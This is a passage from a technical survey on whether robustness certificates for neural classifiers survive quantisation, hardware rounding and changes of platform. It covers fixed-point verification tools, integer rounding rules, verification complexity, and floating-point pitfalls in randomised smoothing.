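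For a car controller with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and an error limit of 0.001, Aster assigned fixed-point widths of 18 to 34 bits in under 50 seconds, while an earlier general-purpose tool took more than 2.7 hours. On a configurable chip, Aster's version ran in 27 machine cycles and the earlier tool's in 178. The guarantee bounds the difference between the outputs of the fixed-point program and the real-number network for every input in the stated ranges, not just for those in a ball around one input.

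Lohar and colleagues designed Aster for controllers that output continuous values, but the same guarantee could preserve a classifier's certificates if the developer set the error limit below half the smallest proved margin worth keeping. This may require bit widths well above 8, as in the car example.

### Guaranteeing the original class

A classifier's scores can change a lot without changing the class it predicts. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) therefore looks for the minimum precision that preserves the predicted class, instead of bounding the error in the scores.

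Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen guarantee that the quantised network's class matches the original network's by checking each output as the device produces it. Before deployment, their system, CoMPAQt, computes a cutoff d_c for every class c. The cutoff is an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on the margin with which the quantised network can output c when the original network would output a different class. If the device outputs c with a margin above d_c, the original network would also output c.

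If the margin is too small, the device runs a more precise version. Suppose the cutoffs for some class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit version predicts that class with a margin of 2. The device skips the 12-bit version, whose margin would probably also be below its cutoff, and runs the 16-bit version. If the 16-bit margin is above its cutoff, the device returns that version's answer. Otherwise it runs the original network.

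Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that the combined system always returns the same class as the original network. Every certificate for the original network therefore also holds for the combined system at the same radius, including those with the smallest margins, which the transfer condition would discard.

The guarantee requires extra computation because the cutoffs are conservative. The table shows results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The last column shows the calculated computation for multiplications when the device starts at the width shown, compared with that of the float32 network.

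| Starting width | Test images where the quantised network agrees with the original | Test images above the cutoff | Reduction in multiplication cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.66% | 13.95% | 2.7 times |
| 12 bits | 99.91% | 90.98% | 3.2 times |
| 16 bits | 99.99% | 99.42% | 2.2 times |

The 8-bit network nearly always agreed with the original, but the device could confirm the agreement for only one image in seven. Starting at 12 bits therefore took less computation than starting at 8. Averaged over all the networks tested, computation fell by a factor of 3.8. This figure is an estimate from a formula based on the number of bits, not a measurement of time or energy. The device must also store several versions of the network.

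In 10,000 simulated flights using collision-avoidance networks with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, the combined system followed the original network's path every time. Ordinary 8-bit versions strayed by an average of 72,104 feet, and 16-bit versions by 4,669 feet. Larger networks are difficult for the solver because it must consider every possible input, but it can stop at its 1.5-hour limit and return a looser cutoff that is still valid.

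CoMPAQt's proof assumes real arithmetic for both networks, apart from the quantisation steps. On a device, the sums and biases stay in floating point, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave hardware rounding to future work. To account for this rounding, a developer would have to raise the cutoffs slightly and prove separately that the certificates hold for the original network as the device executes it. CoMPAQt also extends MIPVerify and uses Gurobi, a combination that Zombori and colleagues caused to produce wrong results.

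### Integer sums do not depend on order

Integer addition has the advantage of involving no rounding, so every summation order gives the same total as long as nothing overflows. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, the product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more. For 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, this comes to 26 bits. By the same formula, a 32-bit register can hold the sum of 65,536 such products.

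Giacobbe and colleagues' verifier relies on being able to reorder the network's sums without changing its output. They grouped each sum into a balanced tree because the solver ran out of time on every network above 6 bits when terms were added one after another.

A certificate for an integer network holds on any processor that performs the same integer operations, whatever its vector width, number of cores or thread scheduling. Integer networks are therefore the easiest to run with bit-identical results on different hardware.

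A network labelled "8-bit" may not use integer arithmetic throughout, so its results can differ between platforms. In the networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study, the inputs to each multiplication are quantised, but the device adds the products in floating point. Rounding the sum to an integer can then magnify a tiny difference. If one platform computes 37.4999 and another 37.5001, the next layer receives 37 on the first and 38 on the second.

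Even with integer sums, the total must be rescaled to fit the next layer's format, and the rules for this vary:

- **Rounding.** QEBVerif's model rounds to the nearest integer, while Lohar and colleagues cut off the extra digits, the default in some circuit-design software. A total of 11 divided by 4 becomes 3 under one rule and 2 under the other.
- **Negative totals.** Giacobbe and colleagues describe their rule as rounding towards zero but implement it by shifting bits to the right, which rounds down. For −11 divided by 4, rounding towards zero gives −2 and the shift gives −3. If the neuron then adds a bias of 3, its output is 1 in one case and 0 in the other.
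- **Biases.** Some designs round before adding the bias and others afterwards. With a rescaled total of 2.3 and a bias of 0.3, rounding each to the nearest integer gives 2, but rounding their sum gives 3.
- **Saturation.** Some hardware holds a running total at the largest representable number instead of letting it overflow. With a limit of 127, adding 100, 100 and −100 from left to right gives 27, while cancelling the last two first gives 100. The order matters again.

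*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) includes the rounding and overflow rules in its definition of the arithmetic, along with the number of bits. A certificate for an integer network should specify all of these and fix the quantisation scales, which some systems recalculate for each batch.

### The cost of certifying the integer network directly

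Giacobbe and colleagues' method certifies the integer network with its rounding included, so it doesn't assume real arithmetic. But it is slow, and the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to nearly 9 hours at 10 bits. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, it proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits and ran out of time on every image at 7 bits or more.

A developer who tries several widths could save time by reusing parts of earlier proofs. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes one way to do this within a single network. The verifier proves that every value in some set at a middle layer leads to the right class, and stores that set as a template. If a new region's values at that layer all lie inside the template, the proof is finished.

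Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) transfer proofs between similar networks, including versions of a network quantised in different ways. Quantisation also changes the later layers, so a template proved for the original network must be proved again before it can support a certificate for the quantised one. Reusing templates can make verification faster, but the guarantee still depends on how accurately the verifier models the quantised arithmetic. The speed-ups have so far been limited. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), FastCert, which chooses templates automatically, was at most 2.10 times as fast as verification without templates. Where reuse was effective, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse.

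In theory, verifying a quantised network need not be harder than verifying a real-number one. Alsmann and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the inputs and the forbidden outputs. A robustness certificate that limits the change to each pixel fits this description, with one check for each competing class. The result still holds if the verifier is given the original weights and a number format and must quantise the network itself.

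Verifying a network already quantised to a given format is NP-complete, even when the specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. Many readers had concluded from a 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues that quantisation makes verification PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and researchers generally believe it is larger than NP. Alsmann and colleagues trace the extra difficulty to the paper's bit-level specifications, and it arises only when the number of bits is part of the problem's input.

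When the number format is part of the input and the specifications are bit-level, verification is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. The exact complexity for general floating-point formats is still open. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. That conclusion is optimistic in practice, because two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in running time, and Giacobbe and colleagues' solver took much longer with each added bit.

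### Computing only as many digits as a decision needs

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes computing the leading digits of each result first and producing more only if the next step needs them, instead of using a fixed precision. A ReLU, for example, can return zero as soon as its input is known to be negative. If the device continues until each comparison is settled, its decisions match those of the real-number network, and a real-number certificate would apply without a deviation bound.

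In one example network, the device made about 8.9 million comparisons between numbers, working in blocks the size of an 8-bit floating-point number. In the convolutional layers, 0.4% of comparisons needed a second block and none needed a third. In the layers that pick the largest of several values, 18.3% needed more than one block, and the longest took 1,151. The longest comparisons were between exactly equal numbers that the network had computed in different ways, so the device never found a digit that differed.

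The software version of the method runs but has significant overhead, and Kushner and colleagues are still developing the hardware meant to remove it. They have not yet shown that the method is fast enough for an embedded device, or run a certified network on it.

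## Randomised smoothing on a second processor

Certificates from randomised smoothing carry over to another processor more easily than the other kinds. The smoothing theorem places no conditions on the base classifier (the network that votes), so that classifier can be the network as executed, including its rounding and any random variation in its results. Nobody has to know the summation order or bound the rounding error. The random noise is the weak point, because processors round it too.

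### From noisy copies to a radius

To find the lower limit p in the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of x to guess the winning class, c. They then count how often the network outputs c on 100,000 fresh copies and use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn that count into p with 99.9% confidence. If p is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

The formula comes from asking how far the probability of c can fall between x and another input x′ at distance d. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two overlapping clouds, so a network that returns c on nearly all of the first cloud must also return it on much of the second. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible network separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x to x′. Even for that network, the probability of c at x′ is at least

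Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, c still wins at least 62% of the votes at a distance of 1.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier's exact output, which a deployed system can only estimate by classifying noisy copies of the input and taking a majority vote. It usually uses fewer copies than were used for certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving the input towards the edge of the certified ball, where the two leading classes are almost tied. Within the certified radius, the system will therefore very rarely return a wrong class, but it may abstain.

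### The radius on another platform

Suppose platforms A and B return different classes on at most a fraction q of the noisy copies of x. Whenever B fails to return c, either A also fails to return c or the two platforms disagree. The first happens with probability at most 1 − p and the second with probability at most q, so B returns c with probability at least p − q. Applying the smoothing theorem to B's executed network gives the radius

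σΦ⁻¹(p − q)

provided that p − q is above one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the radius falls from about 1.163 to 1.145.

This derivation is elementary. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result for a network and a modified version of it, such as a quantised one. The proof does not require the two networks to have the same weights or number format.

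The developer needs q only for noisy copies of x itself, because the smoothing theorem extends B's result at x to the rest of the ball. Δ in the transfer condition, by contrast, must cover the whole ball. An attacker who finds an input that A and B classify differently gains little, since it is only one of many inputs that could be sampled for the vote.

However, B's behaviour must not change after certification. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the base classifier's output must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. A platform that recalculates its quantisation scale for each batch breaks this rule because the votes influence one another. If B's summation order varies from run to run, the theorem still applies as long as the variation is random, with the same distribution during certification and use. An attacker who can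 influence the order by running other work on the same GPU could violate that condition.

### Measuring the disagreement

To bound q, the developer runs both platforms on the same noisy copies and counts the disagreements. If there are none in 10,000 copies, then q is below about 0.0007 with 99.9% confidence, because a larger q would produce such a clean result less than once in 1,000 attempts:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001 gives q ≈ 0.00069

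Both p and q can now be wrong, each with a 0.1% chance, so the new radius holds with 99.8% confidence. Adding the two chances is valid even if the errors are related. Ugare and colleagues therefore reuse the noise and A's stored answers from the original certification, and run only the modified network.

They measured disagreement on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, comparing float32 with float16, bfloat16 and 8-bit integers. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, the average upper limit on the disagreement rate q was between 0.006 and 0.01. The lowest of these limits are about the smallest possible with 1,000 copies, so the true rates were probably lower. The 8-bit networks ran on a CPU and the float32 ones on a GPU, so that comparison covers a change of processor as well as format.

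An alternative is to ignore A and certify again on B. The table compares the two methods for σ = 0.5, assuming that A's certificate used 100,000 copies, that B behaves like A, and that the paired run finds no disagreement. Both methods use 10,000 runs on B and give 99.8% confidence.

| Share of copies assigned to c | Original radius on A | Radius on B from the paired run | Radius on B from a fresh certification |
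|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 1.59 | 1.61 |

The paired run does better when the vote is divided, because q is near zero and takes fewer samples to estimate than a p near one half. When nearly every copy gets class c, p is also easy to estimate, so subtracting q is wasteful. Ugare and colleagues therefore certify from scratch when p exceeds 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.995 on ImageNet.

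For 500 CIFAR-10 images and an 8-bit network, the method cut the time needed to reach the same average radius from 2.91 hours to 0.71. On ImageNet the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 27.82 hours to 22.45. In another CIFAR-10 test, the advantage disappeared once the modified network was given more than about 70% of the original number of samples.

A developer who has time for 100,000 runs per input on B should certify again there. This recovers the full radius if B behaves like A, involves one chance of error instead of two, and doesn't require matching noise between machines. On a device that takes 10 milliseconds per image, certifying again would take about 17 minutes per input, while 10,000 paired runs would take less than two minutes.

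A fresh certification can also take fewer runs if the developer only needs to know whether a particular radius holds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often the certifier checks them. The certifier can therefore stop as soon as the answer is clear, with the same statistical guarantee as a fixed number of runs.

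### Noise that does not overlap

All of this assumes that the noisy copies follow a normal distribution around x. Voráček and Hein showed that floating-point addition can break this assumption badly enough to make a certificate false.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. To turn 1.23 into a number near 0.05, it has to add noise of about −1.18, which it can represent only in steps of 0.01. The result can be 0.05 or 0.06 but nothing in between. If the input is 0, however, the noise can be 0.0512, and so can the result. Anyone who sees 0.0512 therefore knows that the input was not 1.23.

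A base classifier can exploit floating-point rounding. Voráček and Hein's example takes a single number z, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the rounded result equals z. The two would always be equal in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they were equal for practically every noisy copy of a and only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, standard smoothing certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a. This certificate is false, because the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away. The radius of 1.26 comes from a deliberately simple statistical bound, and the usual Clopper–Pearson limit would certify 1.9. Taking more samples makes the false radius larger, because the failure is not due to unlucky sampling.

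Images make the problem worse because they contain so many numbers. For most brightness levels and σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found another level at most two steps away such that at least 1% of noisy values could not have come from both. If two CIFAR-10 images differ in this way in half of their 3,072 values, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. The proof needs the two sets of noisy copies to overlap, but they are almost completely separate, so votes at one image give practically no information about votes at the other.

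They used this to build a binary classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Smoothing certified every image at a radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could combine this classifier with an ordinary network, so that the system produces false certificates on a known test set and behaves normally elsewhere.

The construction is sensitive to the platform. It needs every step to use the same number format, and Voráček and Hein expect it to fail if some steps run in float32 and others in float64. They found no substantial difference between standard and corrected certificates for the ordinary networks they tested.

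Jin and colleagues report a more worrying result: their rounding attack on smoothed MNIST classifiers succeeded up to 21.11% of the time. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They object that the attack apparently accepted a simple majority vote as proof of a changed class, and that it tried many candidates until one succeeded. Near the edge of the ball, where the vote is almost tied, both practices would produce apparent successes by chance. The objection is strong, and the 21.11% should not count as a rate of false certificates.

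### Drawing the noise as whole numbers

Rounding each noisy image to a coarse grid before it reaches the network removes most of the digits that could reveal the original image. Voráček and Hein estimate that, with float32 noise and a grid step of about 0.01, rounding errors could change the gridded image for about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy ImageNet images. In float16, the errors are too large for this method to work. The software that generates normal noise also introduces rounding errors, which are hard to bound.

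Their repair avoids floating-point noise altogether. It relies on the fact that image values are already whole numbers from 0 to 255:

1. Define the base classifier as the network preceded by a step that rounds each noisy value to a whole number and cuts off extreme values.
2. Calculate the probability of every possible whole-number noise value, using software with as many digits as necessary, and store the results as a table of cut-off points between 0 and 2⁶⁴.
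3. For each value in the image, flip 64 fair coins to get a random whole number below 2⁶⁴, and look up the corresponding noise in the table.
4. Add the noise to the image value, which involves no rounding because both are whole numbers.

A draw that lands exactly on a cut-off point is ambiguous, so the certifier counts that noisy copy as a vote against c. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance of even one such draw is below 0.000004. In the earlier one-number example, the repaired method certifies a radius of 0.6, which is correct because the other class is 0.82 away.

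The added computing time is small if the certifier uses one set of noise for all images. On a V100 GPU, the time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, and calculating the table took about four minutes. Using fresh noise for every image raised the time to 31.70 seconds, and on ImageNet it raised the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Sharing the noise leaves each certificate's chance of error unchanged, but several could be wrong together. Accuracy changed little; for one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the share of images certified at any listed radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

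Sharing the noise is safe for certification but not when a deployed system classifies inputs by vote, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can search for an input on which the vote under that noise gives the wrong answer.

Inputs that are not whole numbers need an extra step. The developer can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the certified radius. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid step of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028.

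### What the base classifier may do

With floating-point noise, smoothing implicitly assumes that the last digits of each input value do not affect the base classifier's output. One could try to prove this for each noisy copy, but Voráček and Hein note that the usual Lipschitz bounds for the deep networks used in smoothing lie between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, far too large to be useful. Their repair makes the proof unnecessary because the network never receives those digits. The network may therefore have any architecture, any Lipschitz constant and any internal rounding. The repair still requires that votes not influence one another.

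The repair makes the paired run easier because both machines can receive identical whole-number images. A's and B's networks can still disagree, so the developer still has to subtract q or certify again on B.

Processing between the noise and the network is harmless if the certificate covers it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that if a program clips or rescales a noisy recording, the certificate applies to the network together with that step. If A and B clip differently, the difference adds to q.

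Discarding noisy copies can make the radius invalid. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine copies in ten and gives c 90% of the remaining votes. The smoothing formula requires c's share of all copies, which is only 9%. The same problem could arise on a float16 platform if its software dropped the copies on which the network overflowed. Counting each of those copies as a vote against c, as the repair does with ambiguous draws, keeps the radius valid.

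*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) calculates its certified radius by repeatedly halving an interval, using enough halvings to meet a stated error limit. This controls one source of numerical error in the certifier, but it does not correct noise that is no longer normally distributed.

### Random generators that differ by platform

Computers normally produce random numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a seed. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that the numerical library NumPy uses a generator called PCG64 by default, while PyTorch uses one called Philox. The same seed therefore gives different noise in the two libraries.

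Using unrelated noise on B does no harm to a fresh certification, provided B's generator is good, but it can ruin the result of a paired run. Suppose two identical networks each give c 80% of the votes and a single other class 20%. If they receive unrelated noise, they will disagree on 32% of the pairs, and p − q falls to 0.48. The formula is still valid but no longer certifies anything. The developer should generate the noise once and send it to both machines.

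A biased random number generator is more dangerous. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 that a generator produced, and smoothing then overstated or understated robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. A paired run would not reveal this fault, because both platforms would receive the same biased noise and their results could match perfectly.

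The generator also matters after certification, because B draws new noise for every prediction. If that noise has the wrong distribution, B runs a different smoothed classifier from the certified one. Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true coin flips. Using such a generator with their table of whole-number noise gives every platform the same noise distribution, whatever its floating-point arithmetic.
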